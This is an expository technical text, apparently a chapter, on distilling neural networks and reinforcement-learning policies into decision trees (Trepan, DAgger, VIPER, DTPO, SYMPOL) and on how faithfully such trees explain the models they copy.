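CART splits every node that is still mixed, but Trepan has a limit on the number of tests and has to decide where to use them. It next splits the node with the highest value of

(share of inputs that reach the node) × (share of those on which tree and network disagree).

A node that receives 30% of the inputs and differs from the network on 10% of them scores 0.03, so it comes before a node that receives 5% and differs on 40%, which scores 0.02.

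Craven and Shavlik limited Trepan to 15 tests and compared its trees with C4.5 trees trained on the original labels.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5 | Trepan | Tests in C4.5's tree | Tests in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 155 | 10.0 |
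| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's lead was statistically significant on every dataset except the promoter dataset. Its richer tests don't explain the whole lead, because a method that used the same kind of test but learned from the original labels did worse than Trepan on all four datasets.

Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can generate a 20-year-old patient with the arteries of an 80-year-old and use tests on such unrealistic cases. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, instead sampled from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. They proved that with enough samples, the resulting tree approaches the one that greedy induction would build from unlimited data. Fresh samples therefore remove errors caused by leaves with too little data,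 but not errors caused by greedy choices.

On a cart-pole policy, the method's 31-node tree, built from fresh samples, had a return of 190.0, while a 31-node CART tree trained on the network's actions in a fixed set of states had a return of 35.6. Yet the two trees agreed with the network almost equally often, in 86.8% and 83.8% of test states. Evidently, a tree's return can depend much more on which states it gets wrong than on how many.

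### Why the teacher's own states are not enough

The simplest way to copy a network's policy, called behavioural cloning, is to run the network, record each state with the action it took, and train a tree on the recordings. This works poorly when the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network never visited. For example, a network that is good at balancing a pole on a moving cart keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recordings contain few steep leans. If the tree makes one bad push and the pole tips to 8 degrees, the tree has been trained on few if any similar examples and may well push the wrong way again.

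Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let the student choose a different action from the teacher in a share ε of the teacher's states. Over T steps, the student's total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as

T²ε.

In a 200-step episode of cart-pole, a student with an error rate of 0.1% makes 0.2 mistakes on average. Each mistake can ruin up to 200 steps, so the student can lose up to 40 points per episode on average. For some problems, the loss grows with the square of the episode's length.

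Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples where the student actually goes.

1. Run the teacher and record its states and actions.
2. Train a student on the recordings.
3. Run the student, and for each state it reaches, record the action that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new student.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the student that does best in a final test.

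If an early student lets the pole tip to 8 degrees, the next student trains on examples of what to do at that angle. Labelling every state the student visits would be tedious for a human teacher, but a program can do it by running the network on each one.

With DAgger, the relevant error rate ε is the one in the student's own states, and the extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover at a cost of two points, the loss in the cart-pole example is at most 2 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.4 points. But if one bad push can end the episode, u may be close to 200, and the bound is back at 40.

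Training the student tree on states from its own games made a large difference in Pong, where returns run from −21 to 21. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), Li, Yu and colleagues limited the trees to a size of 80 and used VIPER, a method based on DAgger. The trees reached 21.0 with states from the student's games, but only −7.6 with states from the teacher's games alone. Kohler and colleagues, who distilled about 40,000 policies, also found that DAgger beat behavioural cloning, both on classic control problems such as cart-pole and on simulated robots. Behavioural cloning does better on easy tasks. In Li and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, it produced trees of up to 31 nodes that earned 190.0 out of 200.

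### Weighting states by what is at stake

DAgger normally counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. In the VIPER paper, Bastani and colleagues showed that this can favour a useless student. In a version of their example with 300-step episodes, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left, turns off just before the end and collects 300 points. A prize of 299.5 points lies at the right-hand end. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher in only one of the 100 states it visits, but it misses the turning and earns nothing. A student that always walks right earns 299.5 points, even though it disagrees with the teacher in 99 of its 100 states.

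VIPER therefore gives each state a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over the available actions. V and Q are the teacher's value function and Q-function, so the weight is the most that a single mistake in s can cost if the teacher then takes over.

Consider two cart-pole states, one with the pole about to fall and one with it almost upright.

| State | Q-value of the better push | Q-value of the other push | Weight | Share of the total weight |
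|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to fall | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| Almost upright | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

If the dangerous state and the other state appear equally often in the data, a training set of 1,000 examples drawn by weight will have about 990 of the dangerous state and 10 of the other. CART then chooses its splits almost entirely to predict the right action in the dangerous state.

The whole procedure is as follows.

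1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it visits. In the first round, run the teacher instead.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from all of them, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then test the trees and keep the best.

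Because the weights affect only the sampling in step 4, CART itself needs no changes.

The weights require a Q-function, but policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, produce networks that give only a probability for each action. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability in place of Q. States where one action is much more probable than the others then get more weight than states where the probabilities are similar. But a network can give a high probability to one of two harmless actions, so this is a less direct measure of how much the choice of action matters. Kohler and colleagues used the weighting only with teachers that had learned a Q-function.

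Even with exact Q-values, the weight can overstate the harm of a mistake when there are more than two actions. If the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 0, the state gets a weight of 10, and VIPER penalises the second action as heavily as the third. The same problem arises in the corridor, where a third action ends the episode with no reward in almost every state. Almost all states therefore have equal weight, and the student that always walks left still looks better.

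Li and colleagues avoided this by assigning each action a loss, V(s) − Q(s, a), and choosing splits that lower the total. In the three-action example, the losses are 0, 0.1 and 10. This worked badly for very small trees. On cart-pole, a three-node tree trained this way had a return of 17.8, compared with 175.7 for behavioural cloning. They therefore added a fixed penalty for any disagreement with the teacher. On three control tasks with six tree sizes each, one of their four versions had the highest return in 15 of the 18 cases. The comparison favoured them somewhat, since they tested only three older methods and tuned the penalty by its effect on the return.

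They also pointed out that when the student collects states, early trees play badly and reach states that neither the teacher nor the finished tree would ever visit. Those states stay in the data, and CART may use splits to fit them. In Pong, Li and colleagues' method, which used only the teacher's states, did about as well as VIPER, and its trees visited states much more like the teacher's.

### What the performance bound promises

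Bastani and colleagues proved a bound for the weighted version of DAgger on which VIPER is based. With high probability, at least one of the students satisfies

student's return ≥ teacher's return − Tε − C,

where C is a remainder that barely grows with T. Here ε is the lowest average loss that any allowed policy could achieve on the states from all the rounds, with a mistake in state s counted as w(s). DAgger's factor u has disappeared, because the weights already account for how much each mistake can cost. Many mistakes with an upright pole add little to ε, whereas DAgger's bound multiplies every mistake by the cost of the worst one.

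The bound is only a guide for decision trees, because its proof requires a learner whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy. Such learners exist when the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, with no separate dips where training could get stuck. A tree's loss isn't convex, and CART can miss the best tree even on one fixed dataset, as in the exclusive-or example. A small ε therefore means that a good tree exists, but VIPER may not find it.

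The number of rounds in the theorem also grows with the square of the episode's length, while Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes for Pong. In practice, the evidence that a tree performs well comes from running it or formally verifying the finished tree, which doesn't depend on the bound.

### VIPER's results in 2018

For Pong, the teacher network had learned from images of the screen. The tree instead received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of different depths and recorded the smallest one that reached each return.

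| Return in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (the maximum) | 769 | 7,967 |

At the maximum return, the weighting cut the tree to about a tenth of the size. Even VIPER needed six times as many nodes to reach 21 as to reach 20. The 769-node tree is the smallest found in this experiment, but Li and colleagues later reached 21.0 with a size limit of 80, which suggests that much smaller trees can play perfectly.

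The other tasks needed trees of very different sizes.

| Task | Nodes | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

By later standards, the half-cheetah teacher was weak.

### Extraction in 2025 and 2026

Ringer and Tokic distilled ten networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, then pruned the trees. The table gives eight of their 2026 results and the size of each task, as listed by Kohler and colleagues.

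| Task | Numbers in the state | Actions | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain-car | 2 | 3 choices | −102 | −101 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 choices | 488 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 6 | 3 choices | −86 | −84 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 4 choices | 233 | 149 |
| Lunar lander, continuous | 8 | 2 continuous values | 236 | 262 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 continuous values | 355 | 355 |
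| Half-cheetah | 17 | 6 continuous values | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker | 17 | 6 continuous values | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The trees roughly matched their teachers on the smaller tasks and fell far behind on the two largest. Ringer and Tokic thought the limit of 1,024 leaves was probably the reason. The half-cheetah tree earned only 56% of its teacher's return, compared with 96% for VIPER's tree, but its return was about 1,000 points higher than that of VIPER's tree, and it had at most 2,047 nodes. A tree's share of its teacher's return is therefore hard to interpret by itself, because copying a mediocre policy closely may be easier than copying an excellent one.

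Their most successful pruning method runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. If the return falls too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing each half separately. This check is necessary because a rarely visited node may handle a situation in which a mistake ends the episode.

On the continuous lunar lander, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 120 lowered the return from 236.5 to 154.6, but the tree with 32 leaves scored 206.4, or 78% of the teacher's return. The standard deviation between episodes was 90 to 150 points at these sizes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

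Some decision trees perform better than the networks they are trained to imitate. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations by switching its connections. They recorded the network's actions only when at least one power line was above 85% of its limit, then fitted a tree with 100 leaves (199 nodes) to those actions. They tested the network and the tree on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

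| Controller | Mean reward | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,822 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 5,584 | 59 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and still chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. A test in which the network always took its most probable action would show how much of the tree's gain came from removing that randomness. The tree still briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit in one episode that it completed.

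In the heat-pump study by Van Puyvelde and colleagues, the teacher was a network with a Q-function. It used four numbers (the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature) to choose one of five power levels. The researchers extracted trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests. Like Trepan, their method grows a tree by repeatedly extending the leaf that differs most from the teacher, so easy decisions can end after a test or two. The larger trees earned average daily rewards close to the teacher's.

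### What makes an extracted tree large

Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest to predict, from the properties of a task, how simple its good policies would be. The most important property was the number of state variables, which accounted for 81% of the forest's total importance score when simplicity was measured by computing time and 36% when it was measured by size in bytes. These percentages are rough because there were only 16 tasks. Some of the small policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and half-cheetah, which has 17, though a return of 3,000 counted as solving half-cheetah. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The largest trees tested had 256 leaves, so a bigger tree might have done better.

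Having many state variables matters less if the policy needs only a few of them. In a commercial fighting game with about 200 state variables, the best of Li and colleagues' trees averaged a return of 195, compared with 194 for the network.

Continuous actions make trees larger because each leaf normally holds one fixed action. With two possible pushes, a cart-pole tree can choose the direction with a single test of the sign of the pole's angle. But suppose the correct force equals the angle, with both on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tree's output must be within 0.05 of that force. Each leaf can then cover a range of angles at most 0.1 wide, so the tree needs 20 leaves.

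If the right force is instead the average of two such variables, each leaf covers a rectangle whose sides average at most 0.1. Its area is at most 0.01, and the whole square has an area of 4, so the tree needs 400 leaves. With four variables it needs 20⁴, or 160,000. A real policy visits only a small part of this space and can tolerate larger errors in most of it, which helps explain how a tree can match the swimmer's network with at most 1,024 leaves. But half-cheetah and walker need six forces at once, so two states can share a leaf only if all six forces are nearly the same in both, or if the differences don't matter.

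Putting a formula in each leaf avoids most of these steps. Bastani and colleagues extracted a cart-pole policy with continuous forces from a conventional controller. Their tree had one test and two leaves, each containing a weighted sum of the state variables. It earned the full return of 200, but the reader has to understand the sums as well as the test.

A tree can stay small when the network it imitates mostly repeats a few actions. The power-grid network could choose from 219 actions, but two of them, each rearranging the connections at one substation, dominated the recordings. The tree mostly had to learn when to use those two.

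The choice of features also matters. In Pong, a player needs to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. An axis-aligned tree needs many tests to make this comparison if it receives the two heights separately, but only one if it also receives the difference between them.

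## Can reinforcement learning train a tree without copying a network?

Extraction requires a network that already performs well, and it builds the tree to match that network's actions. Reinforcement learning can instead train a tree to increase its own return, but this is harder than fitting a tree to a fixed set of examples.

One difficulty is that the data change with the policy. An untrained cart-pole policy produces mostly data on falling poles, while a good one produces mostly data on upright poles, so a split that was useful early in training may be useless later. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, note that some earlier methods grew a tree greedily during training and could never revise a split.

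Rewards also arrive late. To judge individual actions, policy-gradient methods estimate the advantage of each one,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better the action was than what the policy normally achieves from that state. Suppose the expected return in cart-pole is 50 before a push and 20 after it, and the push itself earns 1. Its advantage is then about 1 + 20 − 50 = −29. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A popular version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each round of training can usefully move a probability, typically to 20% of its old value.

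Refitting a tree to the latest batch of experience can also discard earlier learning, because the new tree is built from that batch alone. A network keeps what it learned earlier in its weights, which each update changes only slightly. Once the policy keeps the pole nearly upright, the latest batch contains few steep leans, so a new tree may lose the branch that dealt with them.

### Training a soft tree and hardening it

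Silva and colleagues, who ran the user study with cart-pole policies, avoided refitting by training soft trees with policy gradients. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and each update adjusts the whole tree.

Silva and colleagues also compared policy gradients with Q-learning, in which the leaves predict Q-values instead. In their example, an agent moves left or right along a row of states and earns rewards only in two neighbouring states near the middle. A tree with one test is enough for this task. They set its leaves correctly and studied how training would move the test's threshold. With Q-learning, the gradient vanished at additional wrong thresholds, where training could get stuck. Policy gradients didn't have these additional points, so the paper recommends using policy gradients, although they were still not certain to settle on the right threshold.

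The finished soft tree still has to be hardened, which Silva and colleagues did as in the heat-pump study, by keeping one feature per node. Suppose a soft test for cart-pole leans towards pushing right when

0.5 × angle + 0.4 × angular velocity > 0.02.

If we keep only the angle and divide by its weight, the test becomes "angle > 0.04". Suppose the pole leans right by only 0.02 but is swinging right at 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.21, so the soft tree favours a push to the right. The hardened tree pushes left instead, so the pole probably falls.

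*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) measured how much reward soft trees lose when they are hardened. On cart-pole, the soft trees scored the full 500 points, but only 128 after hardening. On pendulum, where a motor must swing an arm upright and hold it there, the return fell from −310 to −1,343 (closer to zero is better). Silva and colleagues had reported that hardened trees earned up to seven times the reward of a tree trained in batches, but the batch-trained tree was a weak baseline.

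### Turning each test into an action

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) changes the task instead of the tree. A Markov decision process (MDP) formally describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In the new task, the policy receives only a lower and an upper bound for each feature of the state. It can take an ordinary action or test a feature, which narrows that feature's bounds but incurs a small penalty.

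In a cart-pole example, the pole's angle runs from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), with 0.5 upright, and each test carries a penalty of 0.01. Two pushes might go as follows.

| Step | Known range of the angle | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | Test whether the angle is above 0.5 (it is) | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | Push right | 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | Test whether the angle is above 0.5 (it isn't) | −0.01 |
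| 4 | 0 to 0.5 | Push left | 1 |

Each push moves the cart and resets the bounds, so the policy starts again with no information. Because the bounds are its only input, it always makes the same first choice, which becomes the root of a tree. A program can build the rest of the tree by running the policy on the bounds that each possible result would produce. The policy can be a neural network during training, because the tree reproduces its choices exactly.

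The penalty discourages unnecessary tests. On a task that required making items in the right order, Topin and colleagues' trees had an average depth of about four and VIPER's had a depth of about six, with nearly equal returns. On the 200-step version of cart-pole, depth-two trees from both methods had returns between 198 and 200.

The same paper uses a driving task to show why copying can be the wrong goal for a small tree. An agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane earns 10% fewer points, and the other two have potholes that deduct 5 points each. A large tree can change lanes to avoid the potholes, but a very shallow one can't store enough positions and does better by staying in the first lane for 45 points. Topin and colleagues' method found that solution when they limited the depth. VIPER's tree hit potholes because it still imitated an expert that changed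 lanes. Topin and colleagues designed the road to have this property, so it isn't evidence of how often real tasks have it.

The new task is harder to learn than the original because the bounds hide most of the state. In step 2, they show that the pole leans right but not how fast it is moving. How often each speed occurs within those bounds also depends on the policy's earlier actions. The policy can't compensate by remembering earlier states or choosing actions at random, because a tree does neither. Finding good policies under these restrictions is an open problem, as Kohler and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 paper on these processes.

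Topin and colleagues had tried to ease the problem with an actor-critic method, which trains one model to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate values (the critic). During training, their critic received the full state, while the actor received only the bounds. Kohler and colleagues tested this arrangement on seven tiny classification tasks, each with 16 points that a tree of depth two could classify perfectly. Neither of the two algorithms they tried consistently found the best tree.

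An exact version, which stored the policy and values in tables and computed the gradient without sampling, always succeeded. Replacing either table with a neural network made the results worse, so the main problem was approximation error. Training often ended with a tree that had no tests at all. A test carries an immediate penalty and helps only if good choices follow it. Early in training the policy hasn't learned those choices, so the algorithm makes tests less probable before they can become useful.

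Tables are practical only for small trees. With d features, p possible thresholds for each and at most M tests in a row, there can be (2pd)ᴹ sets of bounds. Cart-pole has four features, so with three thresholds for each, that is 576 sets for two tests and 331,776 for four. Kohler and colleagues proved that a modified algorithm approaches the best return, but only for classification, where the tree's outputs don't affect which inputs come next. Their experiments didn't include control tasks. Topin and colleagues did get good cart-pole trees, so the method can work on easy control problems even if it isn't reliable.

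### Exact search when the rules are known

If a program has a complete list of the states, rewards and transition probabilities, it can search for the best tree without any trial and error. Vos and Verwer introduced such a method, OMDT, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let φ(s, a) be that expected number, with later visits counting for less by a factor γ per step. The method maximises

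Σ φ(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward, subject to a balance for every state s:

Σₐ φ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a′, s) φ(s′, a′).

The left side counts departures from s, and the right side counts arrivals, either at the start of an episode, with probability p₀(s), or from another state s′. Computers can solve this part quickly. The hard part is the additional constraints that send each state down the tree to a leaf and set φ(s, a) to zero unless that leaf holds action a. Because the balance links all the states, the solver can account for how a test changes which states the agent visits later.

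*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that OMDT was feasible for roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and depths up to about five to seven. On tic-tac-toe, OMDT took hours to overtake VIPER. Cart-pole has continuous states, which would first have to be divided into a grid, and just 20 values for each of its four variables would give 160,000 states.

SPOT works in rounds, starting each one by calculating every state's value under the current tree and how often the agent visits that state. It holds those numbers fixed while it finds the tree that would choose the best actions, then recalculates them for the new tree. Within a round, the states no longer affect one another, so many processors can share the work. The solver also needs to branch only on the tree's tests and leaf actions, whose number doesn't grow with the number of states.

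Xiong and colleagues ran experiments on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, using trees of depth three and a time limit of one hour. Here are the normalised returns for three of the problems.

| Problem | States | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, started from a five-minute OMDT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 625 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.653 |
| firewire | 4,093 | 0.049 | −0.010 | 0.638 |
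| wlan1 | 6,825 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

By itself, SPOT beat OMDT on five problems and did worse on four. When it started from OMDT's tree, it did better on five, equally well on one and worse on three. The paper reports gains of up to 1,202%, but the percentages can mislead because some of the baselines were close to zero. One gain of 506% was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029.

SPOT's optimality guarantee applies to each round, with the old values held fixed. Repeated rounds are certain to reach the best policy only under certain conditions. One is that the tree must be large enough to represent an optimal policy for the whole task, and a small, readable tree may not be.

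### Refitting the tree after every batch

Vos and Verwer's 2024 method, DTPO, does not need a list of states. It uses policy gradients to calculate better outputs for the visited states, then fits a new tree to those outputs, so it never has to differentiate the tree.

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantage of each action.
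3. For each visited state, move the tree's action probabilities a little along the policy gradient.
4. Fit a new regression tree to the moved probabilities with CART's greedy method.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective on that batch. Otherwise keep the old one.
6. Repeat 1,500 times. Every ten rounds, test a copy that always takes the most probable action, and return the best such copy.

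Suppose the first leaf in cart-pole gives pushing left and pushing right a probability of 0.5 each. In one state the pole leans right, and pushing right has an advantage of 1. With DTPO's learning rate of 1, the score for "right" rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the score for "left" falls by 0.5. These scores convert to a target probability of 0.73 for "right". In another state the pole leans left, and pushing right has an advantage of −1, so the target for "right" is 0.27. CART can separate these targets with a test on the pole's angle. If pushing right keeps an advantage of 1 when the pole leans right, the next round raises the target there from 0.73 to 0.82.

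To limit forgetting, DTPO needs large batches, and 50,000 steps sometimes worked better than 10,000 on harder tasks.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree. VIPER's teacher was a network trained by Q-learning. The table gives average returns for six of the tasks.

| Task | VIPER's tree | VIPER's teacher | DTPO's tree | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
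| Cart-pole | 367.10 | 305.57 | 493.75 | 492.62 |
| Cart-pole swing-up (the pole starts hanging down) | 444.02 | 599.08 | 413.62 | 517.10 |
| Pendulum with two possible torques | −207.49 | −153.76 | −628.49 | −149.29 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slippery maze, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten tasks and DTPO on seven. On four of those seven, VIPER's teacher had done worse than the PPO network, so those results reflect the weaker teacher more than any weakness in copying. Tic-tac-toe is better evidence for direct training. The teacher played almost perfectly, but the tree copied from it, which was limited to 16 leaves, scored only 0.67. DTPO trained a tree with the same limit that scored 0.86.

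Pendulum is the opposite case. VIPER's tree shows that 16 leaves are enough for a return of about −207, but DTPO ended at −628. The PPO network learned the task well, so the cause is probably DTPO's search for a tree. Vos and Verwer acknowledge that their method can get stuck in local optima.

The averages come from only three training runs. In a separate experiment with 50,000-step batches, Vos and Verwer took the best of six runs at each tree size. DTPO then did better than VIPER on cart-pole swing-up with 16 to 128 leaves, although VIPER had the higher average in the table. The two methods performed similarly overall at 128 leaves. On ordinary cart-pole, four leaves were enough for a nearly perfect return.

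Parts of a larger tree can also be readable. A DTPO tree for swing-up first divides the track into left, centre and right zones by the cart's position. In the two outer zones, it drives the cart back towards the centre unless the pole is falling outwards. The rules for the two sides mirror each other, although nothing in the training required that.

### Training a hard tree inside PPO

SYMPOL, which Marton, Grams and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates one tree throughout training. It uses GradTree, which trains hard axis-aligned trees with straight-through gradients, within the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The model is an ordinary tree at every step, so it doesn't need to be converted from a soft tree to a hard one after training. For continuous actions, each leaf holds an average action, and training adds random variation around it.

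A change near the root can still redirect many states at once, and the states themselves keep changing. SYMPOL therefore differs from an ordinary PPO setup in several ways:

- It gathers more experience between updates as training proceeds, up to 128 times the initial amount. An early pendulum policy produces repetitive data, so small batches allow fast learning, while a better policy produces more varied data.
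- It increases the batch size at the same rate, which makes later gradients less noisy.
- It applies weight decay to the scores that choose each node's feature and to the leaf values, but not to the thresholds. Smaller scores make it easier for a node to switch to another feature.
- It uses a separate neural network as the critic, so that a small tree doesn't have to estimate values as well.

Marton and colleagues switched off each of these four changes in turn and measured the average normalised reward across their control tasks. They report that each change contributed substantially.

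DTPO also uses a neural network to estimate values during training. Neither method copies a network's actions, and the finished tree runs without one, but a poor value estimate can still lead the tree to learn worse actions.

The next table compares SYMPOL with trees trained to copy a PPO network using a method based on DAgger. Each return is the average over 25 test episodes from five training runs, and each tree size is the average number of nodes.

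| Task | SYMPOL | Nodes | Copy of depth 5 | Nodes | Copy of depth 8 | Nodes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 39 | 446 | 62 | 476 | 315 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | 79 | −97 | 57 | −75 | 173 | −72 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | 55 | −197 | 60 | −150 | 270 | 241 |
| Mountain-car, continuous | 94 | 23 | 97 | 61 | 96 | 312 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | 56 | −1,251 | 62 | −854 | 388 | −191 |

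SYMPOL clearly outscored the trees that copied a network on lunar lander and pendulum, even when those trees had several times as many nodes. But its lunar-lander policy still scored almost 300 points less than the network. VIPER's weighting of important states made little difference on the three tasks where Marton and colleagues could apply it.

SYMPOL started with full trees of depth seven, which have 255 nodes. A simple program then removed tests whose answers were already certain, such as "angle ≤ 0.6" below a branch where the angle is at most 0.5. This left about 50 nodes on average. One cart-pole tree still had 59 nodes, and near its leaves it often tested the cart's position, which isn't necessary for a perfect return.

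SYMPOL matched the network more closely in small grid worlds, where a feature might record whether a nearby square contains lava, which a tree can check exactly with one split. In a world where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, the network 0.760 and the depth-eight copy 0.799. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit these tasks better than tasks governed by physical relationships between continuous variables.

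SYMPOL also worked with A2C, an older and less stable actor-critic algorithm. It again scored 500 on cart-pole, but its return on pendulum fell from −323 to −502.

### A policy that learned the wrong goal

Marton and colleagues used another grid world to show what people can learn from a readable policy. The agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. SYMPOL solved the task every time.

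The tree showed that the agent followed the wall, by keeping an empty square on its left, and avoided stepping into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, but in that one layout, following the wall led there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent learns a skill that works in training but pursues something other than the intended goal.

Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck, as could be expected from the tree's rules. They retrained SYMPOL on randomised layouts. The new tree's rules took account of the goal as well as walls and lava, and the agent solved the altered worlds.

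According to the paper, other policies failed in the same way when the layout changed, but with a neural network someone would have had to think of testing a different layout. Reading the tree exposed the fault before any such test. The example favours the tree, because the world was built to test for misgeneralisation and the researchers knew what to look for. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know about the fault had found it in a larger tree.

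### Direct training and extraction at similar sizes

The two comparisons give opposite results on pendulum. With two possible torques, VIPER's tree beat DTPO's by more than 400 points at the same maximum size, but with continuous torques, SYMPOL beat a copy of similar size by more than 900. The type of action may explain part of the difference. When there are two torques, a leaf in a copied tree only has to get the direction right. When torques are continuous, the leaf replaces many torques with their average, which may not be a good action in any of the states that reach it. SYMPOL also assigns one torque to each leaf, but optimizes it for return.

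Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with copies whose maximum depth was fixed from the start. Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees may be stronger competitors. Their 63-node tree scored 206 on continuous lunar lander, while SYMPOL scored −57 with a tree of about the same size on the version with four discrete actions. The tasks and training budgets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that SYMPOL's advantage over simple copies may not hold against copies pruned for return.

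Before pruning, an extracted tree can contain a lot of detail that the task doesn't need. Ringer and Tokic's trees for mountain-car grew to as many as 340 leaves when the limit allowed it. SYMPOL's trees for the continuous version averaged 23 nodes, and the main rule in one of them was to accelerate in the direction the car was already moving.

Neither approach clearly needs less experience or computing time. DTPO used about 15 million steps of experience, while VIPER and its teacher together used about 14.7 million. DTPO usually finished within two hours and VIPER could take eight, mostly to train the teacher, but Vos and Verwer had not optimised their code. SYMPOL took less than 30 seconds on average for a million steps, almost the same as a network.

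DTPO's and SYMPOL's developers ran the comparisons themselves, and neither comparison included a task as large as half-cheetah. Marton, whose 2026 thesis includes SYMPOL, still lists reinforcement learning among the areas where tree-based models have significant limitations.

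## What does an extracted tree establish about the network it copies?

Suppose a bank extracts a tree from its neural network. If the bank uses the tree to decide on loans, the tree's rules are the bank's rules, and applicants have no reason to care whether the tree matches the network. If the bank keeps using the network and gives applicants the tree as an explanation, the explanation can be wrong about how the bank decides wherever the two models differ.

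Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) made the same distinction in *Approximation Trees*. They argued that a tree that makes the predictions can explain them even if chance partly determined its structure, but that a tree people read to learn about the network should come out the same when someone repeats the extraction.

### Finding faults with an imperfect copy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining models they can't follow. She warned that explaining black-box models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

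If an extracted tree agreed with the bank's network on every input, the bank could use the tree and drop the network. Otherwise, the tree misdescribes the network on some inputs, and applicants can't tell from the tree whether their own case is affected. If the two models disagree on 5% of 10,000 applications, the tree explains 500 decisions that the bank never made. The bank could identify those 500 by running both models on every application. The other explanations would match the network's decisions, but not necessarily its reasons.

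Rudin later proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* predicts that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. Even proving that no decision tree is similarly accurate would require an exhaustive search, which is practical only for shallow trees.

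An imperfect tree can still expose faults in the model it copies. In their 2017 paper on model extraction, Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, but left the time until its return among the features, which reveals the answer. They repeated this on ten random divisions of the data and extracted a seven-node tree each time. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was at the root of six.

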